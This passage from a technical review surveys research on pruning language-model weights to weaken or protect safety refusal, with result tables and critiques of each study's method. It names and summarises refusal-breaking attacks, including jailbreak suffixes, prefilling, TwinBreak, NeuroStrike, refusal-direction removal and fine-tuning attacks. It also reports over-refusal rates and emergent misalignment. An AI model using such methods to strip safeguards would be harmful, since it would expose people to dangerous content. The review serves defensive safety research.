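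| Pruning at 50% | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, with suffix | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, with suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, scored on refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, scored on Alpaca | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| By size | 60% | 35% | not reported | not reported |

On plain requests, the choice of texts used to score the weights made little difference. Under attack, scoring them on refusal texts prevented most of the damage in both models. Pruning weights by size, which uses no texts, did far worse. This is another reason not to treat "50% sparsity" as a single condition. The test probably favours the refusal texts somewhat because they came from the same benchmark. It also used keyword matching to identify refusals.

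Scoring on refusals can also lower a model's performance on other tasks. In Chhabra and Khalili's experiments, Llama 2 got 36.0% on a set of science questions with refusals and 40.5% with Alpaca, though it did better with refusals on one of the other four tests.

They suggested that pruning weakens safety by moving the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Their results don't fit this explanation well. For Llama 2, the direction's cosine similarity with the original was 0.35 when the pruning scores came from refusals and 0.54 when they came from Alpaca, so the direction had moved further in the safer model. The same was true for Llama 3, at 0.73 and 0.90. Part of the shift may be an artefact, because the method for finding the direction often picked the new one from a different layer or token position.

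The original direction was still useful for repair. Without any training, Chhabra and Khalili slightly strengthened the part of one layer's output that lies along it. For the Llama 2 scored on Alpaca, this cut the ASR with suffixes by about 10 points, a relative drop of 41%, and changed scores on ordinary tasks by no more than a point.

### Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning

All these methods choose which weights to remove before anyone uses the model. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, introduce Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), which makes that choice again for each batch of prompts. AAPP extends the earlier Probe Pruning technique, which runs a small part of the input through a few layers to predict which parts of the model it can skip.

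AAPP removes channels. A channel is one of the numbers that a layer receives, together with all the weights that multiply it. Before using the model, Patel and colleagues record how active each channel is on general text, on harmless prompts and on harmful ones. For each new batch, the method then works as follows:

1. It selects the most important tokens from the hidden states and runs only these through the next few layers.
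2. It compares the channel activity from this probe with the records for harmless and harmful prompts.
3. If the activity looks more like the harmful record, it protects the channels that are most active on harmful prompts.
4. It fills the remaining places with the channels that have the highest importance scores, removes the rest and runs the full input.

The probe's activity is compared with the harmful and harmless records using the KL divergence. Suppose there are only two channels and the probe's activity splits between them as (0.8, 0.2). If the harmful record is (0.7, 0.3) and the harmless one is (0.4, 0.6), the divergences are 0.03 and 0.33, so the probe is closer to the harmful record. The published rule swaps the two terms, so it would protect the channels when a prompt looked harmless. This is probably a misprint, since the paper describes the rule correctly elsewhere.

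With 1,000 channels and a pruning ratio of 0.3, AAPP keeps 700. For a prompt that looks harmful, it reserves 300 of the 700 for the protected channels and chooses the other 400 by importance. It never prunes the first six or last three layers.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of the time with AAPP, 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. The paper's headline gain of 50% is relative to ordinary Probe Pruning, a difference of 19 percentage points. The table gives the relative gains for all three models.

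| Model | Gain over Probe Pruning | Gain over random pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 48% |

The paper attributes the middle row to Llama 2 a second time, but the figures presumably belong to Qwen.

A higher refusal rate could also mean more refusals of harmless prompts. To check this, Patel and colleagues measured how accurately the pruned models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the unpruned model's judgments as the correct answers. Compared with Probe Pruning at the same pruning ratio, AAPP raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.1% for Llama 2 and from 82.0% to 85.8% for Qwen, so it didn't simply refuse everything. The size of the Llama 2 gain is uncertain because the paper's text lists Probe Pruning's accuracy as 57.5% instead of 62.4%. With AAPP, Llama 2 was still wrong about a quarter of the time by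 this measure.

These results show that AAPP preserves more refusal than Probe Pruning, but not that it preserves most of the unpruned model's refusal, because the comparison of refusal rates leaves out the unpruned models. Scoring the unpruned models as perfect also hides their mistakes. The researchers didn't test maths, knowledge or other ordinary tasks, so protecting some channels might mean pruning others that the model needs for those tasks.

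It is also unclear why the method works. Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include the ones that produce refusals, but those channels could just as well represent the topic or the style of a jailbreak. The researchers didn't test this by removing only the protected channels and checking whether refusals disappeared.

The records of harmful and harmless activity came from WildJailbreak too, so the gate might miss jailbreaks written in another style. The gate also combines activity across a batch of 20 prompts in these tests, so one jailbreak among 19 harmless prompts could be hard to detect. If the gate detects harmful prompts reliably, a simpler option would be to run the whole model on them and prune only for the rest. That would take more computation on a small share of prompts but avoid guessing which channels matter for refusal.

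## Locating the weights that refusal depends on

Pruning can protect refusal selectively only if some weights matter more for refusing than others. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that removing less than 3% of the weights in Llama 2's chat models was enough to break refusal. Many later methods assume that safety depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. But recent experiments suggest that searching for these weights with different sample texts finds different weights.

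### Comparing two rankings

A weight that scores as important for refusals may also matter for other text, because a model has to understand the request and write a grammatical reply even when it refuses. Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight twice, once on Llama 2's refusals of AdvBench requests and once on ordinary Alpaca instructions. They took the weights near the top of the refusal ranking and discarded any that were also near the top of the Alpaca ranking.

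Suppose a neuron has eight incoming weights, labelled a to h, and these are the top four in each ranking.

| Rank | Scored on refusals | Scored on general texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c | c |
| 2 | f | b |
| 3 | a | h |
| 4 | b | a |

With a cutoff of three, the refusal list is c, f and a. Weight c is also in the general top three, so it is removed, leaving f and a. With a cutoff of four, b joins the refusal list, but a, b and c are all in the general top four, so only f is left. The "safety weights" therefore depend partly on the cutoff the researcher chooses. Wei and colleagues tried many pairs of cutoffs and published the best results.

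The researchers also searched for directions instead of individual weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix is a sum of up to 4,096 simple components, called ranks, each of which affects the layer's output along a single direction. They looked for ranks that mattered for refusals and were at right angles to those that mattered for general texts.

### Removing or freezing the weights

Wei and colleagues tested the pruned models on 100 other AdvBench requests in three ways: alone, with an added suffix designed to break refusal, and with five random attempts at each request, counted as a success if any attempt succeeded. They measured general ability as average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests. The table shows some of the published results.

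| Model | Weights removed | ASR, plain | ASR, suffix | ASR, five attempts | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53% | 13% | 84% | 86% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.72% | 96% | 98% | 92% | 54% |

With less than 1% of its weights removed, the 7B model kept its original accuracy of 58% and still refused most plain harmful requests, but it complied under almost any attempt to bypass its refusals. Making it comply with plain requests took more pruning, which lowered its accuracy to 51%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

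Removing ranks separates safety from ability more cleanly. Removing six of the 7B model's 4,096 ranks in each matrix raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests to 71% and left accuracy at 58%. The separation was less clean in the 13B model. In the published settings that kept its accuracy at 60% or more, the ASR on plain requests was at most 41%.

Wei and colleagues had to exclude generally important weights from the set they removed. When they simply removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, the 7B model's accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The model had largely stopped working, so its high ASR, measured by keyword matching, is little evidence that it had specifically lost the ability to refuse.

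The researchers also tried removing the weights that scored lowest on refusals, which is closer to what a developer would want to do. The 7B model kept refusing nearly all plain requests even with about half its weights gone, and became slightly harder to break with repeated attempts. Removing just 10% of its weights at random pushed its accuracy below 50%. The 13B model also became slightly more robust when the researchers used the gradient-based score, but removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made it easier to break. The suffix results are weak evidence about either model, because the researchers had optimised the suffixes for the original 7B model and didn't redo this after pruning.

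If refusal depends on particular weights, freezing them during fine-tuning might protect it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on small numbers of Alpaca examples while freezing the highest-scoring safety weights, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
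| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples but hardly at all with 50, even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If so, knowing which weights a model currently uses to refuse does little to protect it from later training.

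This was a harsh test, though. Luxi He and colleagues measured an ASR of only 13.0% after training the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples. Keyword matching may explain part of the gap, but Wei and colleagues probably trained more aggressively too. Freezing might protect the model better under gentler training.

### Searching again with different texts

Methods that assume a small safety region are still common. For example, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) assumes that a sparse set of neurons controls safety and edits the model on that basis.

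Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set three conditions for a real safety region. Changing the region should change how the model handles harmful requests, this should be possible without damaging other abilities, and searches with different safety datasets should find the same region. Earlier researchers had mostly checked the first two, so Li, Su and colleagues tested the third.

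They measured agreement with intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights that appear in every region divided by the number that appear in at least one:

IoU = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ| / |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ|.

If two searches each find 10 weights and six are the same, they find 14 different weights between them, and the intersection over union (IoU) is 6/14, or 0.43. Identical sets have an IoU of 1. If four of the six shared weights, and none of the others, also matter for general ability, excluding them leaves 10 different weights, two of them shared, and the IoU falls to 0.20.

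The researchers ran each search with ten datasets, one from the method's original paper and nine sampled from a large public collection of harmful requests. They tested four methods. The gradient-based score and Wanda select individual weights. The two newer methods are SafeNeuron, which selects whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, and NLSR, which selects weights within LoRA's additions. The ranges in the table cover different cutoffs.

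| Method | Model | IoU | IoU, generally important weights excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient score | Llama 2 7B | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Gradient score | Llama 2 13B | 0.28–0.42 | 0.15–0.24 |
| Gradient score | Mistral 7B | 0.30–0.42 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Gradient score | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.35–0.46 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Wanda | Llama 2 7B | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Wanda | Llama 2 13B | 0.55–0.70 | 0.25–0.33 |
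| Wanda | Mistral 7B | 0.56–0.69 | 0.28–0.37 |
| Wanda | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57–0.69 | 0.26–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| SafeNeuron | Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SafeNeuron | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| NLSR | Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The overlap falls sharply in every row once the generally important weights are removed, so much of the overlap between the ten searches came from weights that the model uses for everything. Wanda's high starting figures probably have a similar explanation, because its score depends partly on a weight's size, which doesn't change with the sample text.

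Li, Su and colleagues reasonably conclude that these methods don't find a stable region, but "low to moderate" overlap understates the agreement. A weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten regions, and ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share essentially none. An IoU of 0.29 means that at least 29% of each region is common to all ten. Most of the methods repeatedly find the same small set of weights, while a large part of each region varies.

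However, nine of the ten datasets came from the same collection, so the agreement looks better than it would across unrelated data. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding one of these nine datasets last reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, while adding the original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%, even though its requests differed only slightly in meaning.

The researchers also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For the gradient score and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings tended to give more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations rest on only ten pairs of datasets, from five categories, so some could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.28.

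A fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of neighbouring layers. Li, Su and colleagues confirmed its first step, finding that the models began to separate harmful from harmless requests in about the same middle layers whichever dataset they used. They couldn't reproduce the second step, which finds the block's exact boundary by scaling layers up or down and counting refusals. In Llama 2, the refusal count peaked at several different boundaries, and the peaks moved when the prompts changed. LARF chooses its layer with a similar scaling test, so its choice may be just as sensitive to the prompts.

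The SafeLayer and SafeNeuron papers had both reported that freezing their regions preserved safety during fine-tuning, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found. The studies froze different parts of the model, so both results could be right. The overlap figures can't settle this, because Li, Su and colleagues compared only which weights the searches selected and didn't remove or freeze the ten regions to see whether each had the same effect on refusal.

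### Directions that serve both safety and ability

Safety could also depend on a set of directions spread across many weights, which a search for individual weights might miss. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers started with the alignment update, the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its base model. They found the main directions of this update, which span a subspace, and asked whether harmful fine-tuning relied on them more than useful fine-tuning did. If P projects onto the subspace and Δ is the change made by fine-tuning, then PΔ is the part inside the subspace and Δ − PΔ is the part outside it. They could keep either part and discard the other.

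The subspace held about the same share of the weight change whether the models had trained on maths problems or harmful answers. Changes inside it affected both maths accuracy and harmfulness more than equally large changes in random directions did. In one experiment, the smallest Qwen2.5 model trained on maths problems with harmful examples mixed in. Keeping only the part of the weight change in the top half of the alignment directions gave a maths accuracy of 55% and a harmfulness score of 1.80 out of 5, compared with 52% and 1.68 for the part in an equal number of random directions.

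Discarding the part inside the subspace didn't selectively remove the harm either. Harmfulness fell about as fast as with random directions, while maths accuracy fell faster. This may help explain SafeLoRA's poor trade-off between safety and accuracy, since that method uses the alignment update in a similar way.

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of different updates and found that the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. When the researchers used models trained specifically on safe answers, the useful and safety updates overlapped most. They got similar results from a model trained for safety on preferred and rejected answers.

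Their last test compared hidden states, and it supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. The hidden states for harmful prompts covered much the same directions as those for maths prompts, which they took as evidence against a distinct safety subspace. But two groups can share a direction and still be easy to tell apart. If all the harmless prompts sit at 2 on a line and all the harmful ones at 5, both groups lie along the same line, and a cutoff at 3.5 separates them perfectly. Cao and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless requests, even in models that no longer refused. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, about half of Llama 2's attention heads allowed a simple classifier to do this with over 95% accuracy.

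The evidence about weights is stronger, but it covers only the largest directions of each update. A safety mechanism that involved a few small changes would be hard to detect this way. Aligning a model also teaches it to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that the largest directions affect more than safety.

### Breaking refusal without finding where it is stored

Wei and colleagues' results are compatible with the later ones, because removing a few weights can disrupt refusal even if safety isn't stored in them. Two searches could find largely different weights, and removing either set could break refusal, just as removing either the fuel pump or the battery stops a car.

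There is still a substantial case that refusal is localised in some way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows that the choice of weights clearly matters for harmful answers. In its control experiment, removing the targeted weights sharply reduced harmfulness, while removing the same number of random weights of similar size did almost nothing. Refusal could also depend on a narrow connection that would break if a few weights were damaged, as in the routing explanation that Guo and colleagues favour.

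However, a region that changes with the dataset is a poor basis for a guarantee. Li, Su and colleagues offer three possible reasons why it changes. Different requests may use different circuits, the region may have no sharp boundary, or other neurons may take over when the usual ones are unavailable. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but each would be a problem for a developer who freezes one list of weights and assumes this protects refusal.

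Pruning doesn't require locating the refusal weights as completely as freezing does. A developer who removes the weights that matter least for refusal doesn't have to find every weight that matters, and one who prunes to repair a fine-tuned model only has to find weights whose removal makes the model safer. Both can check the result by testing the pruned model. Since the weights' scores depend on the texts used to compute them, the tests should include kinds of harm that those texts didn't cover.

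### Training refusal to spread

If refusal depends too heavily on a few neurons, a developer could train the model to refuse without them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) did this with four models in *Addition by Subtraction*. Unlike the pruning methods described so far, theirs requires retraining, with gradient updates to nearly all of the model's layers. It prunes neurons only temporarily during training, and the finished model has all of them.

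The method first identifies neurons that behave very differently on harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. It sets the most important of these to zero and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. As training continues, it switches off more of the identified neurons until the model has to refuse without any of them, and then it restores them all. The training data consisted of 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, plus 1,000 harmless examples to preserve ordinary behaviour.

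Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the models against two attacks that remove safety neurons, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, and a third that removes the refusal direction from the hidden states. The first three columns of results give average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of harmful requests the models answered across ten kinds of reworded prompts, such as role play and false claims of authority.

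| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed | Reworded prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

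TwinBreak searched for safety neurons again in each retrained model, so the training hadn't just moved refusal to another small set of neurons that the same search could find. Tripling the pruning rounds raised TwinBreak's scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The improvement on reworded prompts is more surprising, because the training included no such attacks.

Some of the benefit came from the extra safety training. On Gemma, the same training without any pruning lowered TwinBreak's score from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full improvement. Switching off random neurons lowered it only slightly more, to 0.50. Removing all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38, while removing them gradually lowered it to 0.23, perhaps because a model that loses them all at once has too little refusal left to build on.

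The retrained models kept most of their general ability. The largest loss was 3.7 points, on science questions for Llama 3 8B. Scores on a truthfulness test rose by 9 to 14 points in all four models. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 1% and 4%, but this test was fairly easy for the models because the researchers had trained them on 150 of the benchmark's 250 safe prompts and tested them on the other 100.

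Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, used a similar idea on ten models. They switched off safety neurons only while training on harmful requests, and trained the complete model to match its original answers to harmless requests. Before this training, removing safety neurons made the models answer between 80 and 279 of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards they answered between 1 and 44, even though the attack included a new search for the neurons. The training sometimes reduced ability, as with Gemma 7B, whose accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 33.2% to 26.5%.

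Both papers support the view that refusal has no fixed location, since training can make a model rely less on the neurons it used before. But neither tested whether refusal survives benign fine-tuning after training has spread it out this way. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko left fine-tuning attacks out of their study, and Ying and colleagues assumed an attacker who removes neurons but doesn't retrain the model. Refusal may not survive, because in Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment, fine-tuning broke it without changing the weights that seemed to matter most.

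## Pruning weights linked to harmful answers

A developer can also leave the refusal weights alone and remove weights that help the model write harmful answers. In principle, this could protect a model better than refusal does, because a jailbreak is of little use if the model can't write the harmful answer.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tried removing weights linked to harmful answers without any gradient updates. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that could learn the same task about as well on its own. Si and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves "unsafe tickets" in a model, sparse subnetworks responsible for harmful answers, and that safety training doesn't remove them. They didn't test whether the removed weights could produce harmful answers on their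 own, so in practice an unsafe ticket is a set of weights whose removal makes the model safer.

### From harmful answers to pruned weights

The method treats each weight matrix as a separate component and works as follows:

1. Give the model harmful prompts, limit its answers to 50 tokens, and sort them into safe and unsafe with a classifier, Llama Guard 4, and a list of refusal phrases.
2. Group each set into 32 clusters of similar answers and sample 32 representative examples.
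3. Compute every weight's Wanda score on the unsafe answers and on the safe ones, ignoring the prompts, and divide the unsafe score by the safe score.
4. Standardise these ratios within each component (subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation), then add up the top 10% to get a score for the component.
5. In the component with the highest score, set that top 10% of weights to zero.
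6. Recompute the scores and repeat until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone, then keep the best version found along the way.

Here is an invented example with two components, each with four inputs. The norms measure how active each input is.

| Component and input | Norm, unsafe answers | Norm, safe answers | Ratio | Standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.60 |
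| A2 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | −0.53 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.07 |
| A4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| B1 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.63 |
| B2 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| B3 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | −0.82 |
| B4 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | −0.82 |

The table has no column for the weights because their size cancels out when the unsafe score is divided by the safe one. On input A1, a weight of 0.5 scores 3.0 on unsafe answers and 1.0 on safe ones, while a weight of 0.01 scores 0.06 and 0.02, so both have a ratio of 3. Apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, every weight on the same input has the same ratio, so the method removes whole inputs from a component rather than individually chosen weights.

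B1 is only 20% more active on unsafe answers, while A1 is three times as active. Standardising hides that difference, so if each step removes a quarter of a component, the method starts with B1.

Always pruning the top component is the greedy search. Si and colleagues also used a beam search, which can correct such mistakes because it checks what each cut does. It prunes each of the five top components separately, making five versions of the model. Each version then branches into up to five more, and the search keeps the best five according to

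L = loss on safe answers − loss on unsafe answers.

Good pruning keeps the first loss low and raises the second, so L, the first loss minus the second, should be low. For example, a version with losses of 1.2 and 3.0 has an L of −1.8 and is better than one with losses of 1.1 and 1.5, which has an L of −0.4. The paper describes keeping the versions with the highest L, which would select the worse one. This is probably an error in the text, since the beam search did well in the experiments.

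The method needs harmful prompts but no human-written answers. On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, the greedy search took under eight minutes and the beam search took 41 minutes, both using 18 GB of GPU memory. On the largest model, Mistral-Small, the beam search took 4.6 hours and used 48 GB. Circuit breaking, which uses LoRA to train a model to produce nonsense instead of harmful answers, took 20 minutes on Mistral-7B, about half as long as the beam search, but used 36 GB, twice as much memory.

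In Mistral-7B, the beam search pruned 18 attention output matrices and nine matrices at the end of feed-forward blocks. If each lost 10% of its weights, the model lost a little over 1% overall.

### Fewer unsafe answers and more refusals

Si and colleagues measured the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench, refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from JailbreakBench, and general answer quality, scored out of 10 on MT-Bench. These are the results for Mistral-7B.

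| Method | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Long safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3% everywhere at once | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

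The search matters, since pruning every component equally ruined the model. But even pruning with beam search doubled over-refusal and lowered quality by nearly a point. Beam search results varied on other models.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
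| LLaVA (text and images) | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, weakened by fine-tuning | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The weakened Llama is the only model that became safer while refusing fewer harmless prompts. All of them lost quality.

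Pruning also made jailbreaks less effective. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 53.2% to 17.5% for GCG and from 45.7% to 0.67% for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts over many rounds. It fell from 54.0% to 21.8% for PAIR and from 51.2% to 13.5% for TAP, both of which use a language model to keep rewriting the request. The long safety prompt worked better than pruning against every attack except AutoDAN.

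The unsafe rates may be too low, because an answer counted as unsafe only if it contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "illegal", "unethical" and "As an", so harmful instructions with a warning attached could count as safe. If pruning makes a model add more warnings, this scoring method would exaggerate the improvement.

Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, an increase of 37.5 points, while its rate of unsafe answers fell by only 21.6 points. Many of the new refusals therefore replaced answers that hadn't counted as unsafe.

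### What the losses show

Si and colleagues compared the model's loss on each token before and after pruning. The loss barely changed on the words of harmful prompts. It rose sharply on the first token of unsafe answers and on some later words, such as "nitroglycerin", and fell on refusals such as "I cannot provide". They concluded that pruning discourages harmful answers while preserving the model's understanding.

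The changes in loss on answers fit the higher refusal rate well, but the evidence about whether the model understands harmful requests is weak. Loss on a prompt measures how well the model predicts the prompt's words, and a model can predict "how to build a bomb" without representing the request as dangerous. Asking the pruned model which requests are harmful, and why, would be a more direct test.

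A model that passed that test might still be able to write harmful answers. Cao and colleagues studied fine-tuned models that complied with most harmful requests and found that such requests were still recognisable in the models' hidden states.

### Testing with refusal disabled

A model that refuses more and a model that can no longer write harmful text look the same when given a plain harmful request. To tell them apart, a tester has to disable refusal, for example by removing the weights behind it or by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Useful harmful answers should then return if pruning only strengthened refusal, but not if it removed the ability to write them.

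Orgad, Wei and colleagues ran this test with a different pruning method in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, though Si and colleagues didn't run it on their own pruned models. Orgad, Wei and colleagues removed refusal from a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. They used these answers to compute the gradient-based score (weight times gradient) for each weight, but kept its sign. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3 scores −0.6, so removing it raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.6 and makes that answer less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for Alpaca.

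They removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much this reduced harmfulness on other AdvBench requests when they let trivia accuracy fall by at most five points.

| Model | Prefilling | Prefilling, refusal weights also removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.3% | 95.2% |
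| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |

In Llama, Qwen and the later OLMo, most of the reduction remained without the refusal weights, so stronger refusal can't explain all of it. In Mistral, most of the reduction disappeared. Si and colleagues mainly used version 0.2 of the same Mistral model, so their pruning may also have mostly strengthened refusal. However, their method was different and removed a share of the weights about a thousand times as large.

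Orgad and colleagues think safety training gradually separates the weights for harmful answers from those for everything else. The difference between the two OLMo versions fits this view, but preference training also changed other things.

The effect was smaller on requests from a different benchmark, HEx-PHI. With prefilling and no refusal weights, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). Pruning clearly impaired the ability to write harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen 32B kept a good deal of it.

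Attempts to disable refusal can also fail. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained models that mostly kept refusing after attacks removed their refusal neurons. A model that still refuses after such an attack could seem to have lost the ability to give harmful answers. Of the four pruned-model answers that Orgad and colleagues published from this test, two contain fragments of refusals, such as "not safe, legal", and two are a single letter repeated.

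### A small set of weights shared across harms

Removing weights that Orgad and colleagues found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Removing the next-ranked weights worked less well. When the researchers used the same method to remove factual knowledge, the ability to write harmful answers also declined, so the method can't isolate every ability.

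The weights linked to harmful answers are few but spread across many layers. In Llama, they had to be pruned from half the layers to match the effect of pruning them from every layer, and no half was enough in either Qwen model. By contrast, removing refusal weights from five to seven neighbouring layers was enough to disable refusal.

The pruned models kept most of their general ability, with the largest loss in following instructions. The damage was greater on harmless topics close to harmful ones. Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5 14B still answered nearly all of them but apologised first 73% of the time.

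Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the pruned Llama could still recognise harmful requests. With prefilling to get past refusals, it identified all of them, but it also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Its explanations of why requests were harmful scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. Pruning therefore left the model's recognition mostly intact but less precise. Without prefilling, the model refused every request for an explanation, which would make it useless to a content moderator.

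### A separate set for emergent misalignment

The same technique can reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice in one narrow area makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, dangerous sports tips or risky financial advice. They used the resulting models' answers to 1,000 more prompts to choose which weights to prune, removed those weights from the original models, and repeated the fine-tuning.

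The pruned models learned to give the bad advice just as well as the unpruned ones, but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects in every combination of model and dataset. Pruning weights chosen with one kind of bad advice often helped with another kind too. Pruning sometimes had side effects, and one version of Qwen2.5 14B became much worse at coding.

Removing the weights a model uses to answer harmful requests only occasionally affected emergent misalignment. An earlier version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* argued that the concentration of those weights explains emergent misalignment. The later results suggest that harmful answers and emergent misalignment depend largely on different weights.

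### Whether the ability comes back

Si and colleagues didn't fine-tune their pruned models, but Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on both benign and harmful data. These were the harmfulness scores on HEx-PHI, without any jailbreak, after one epoch of fine-tuning on Dolly.

| Model | Not pruned | Pruned before fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
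| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

Pruning prevented most of the harm in Llama but only about a third in the larger Qwen. The models could still refuse in this test, so the pruned ones may have done better partly because they started out more cautious. Orgad and colleagues didn't report how well the models learned from Dolly.

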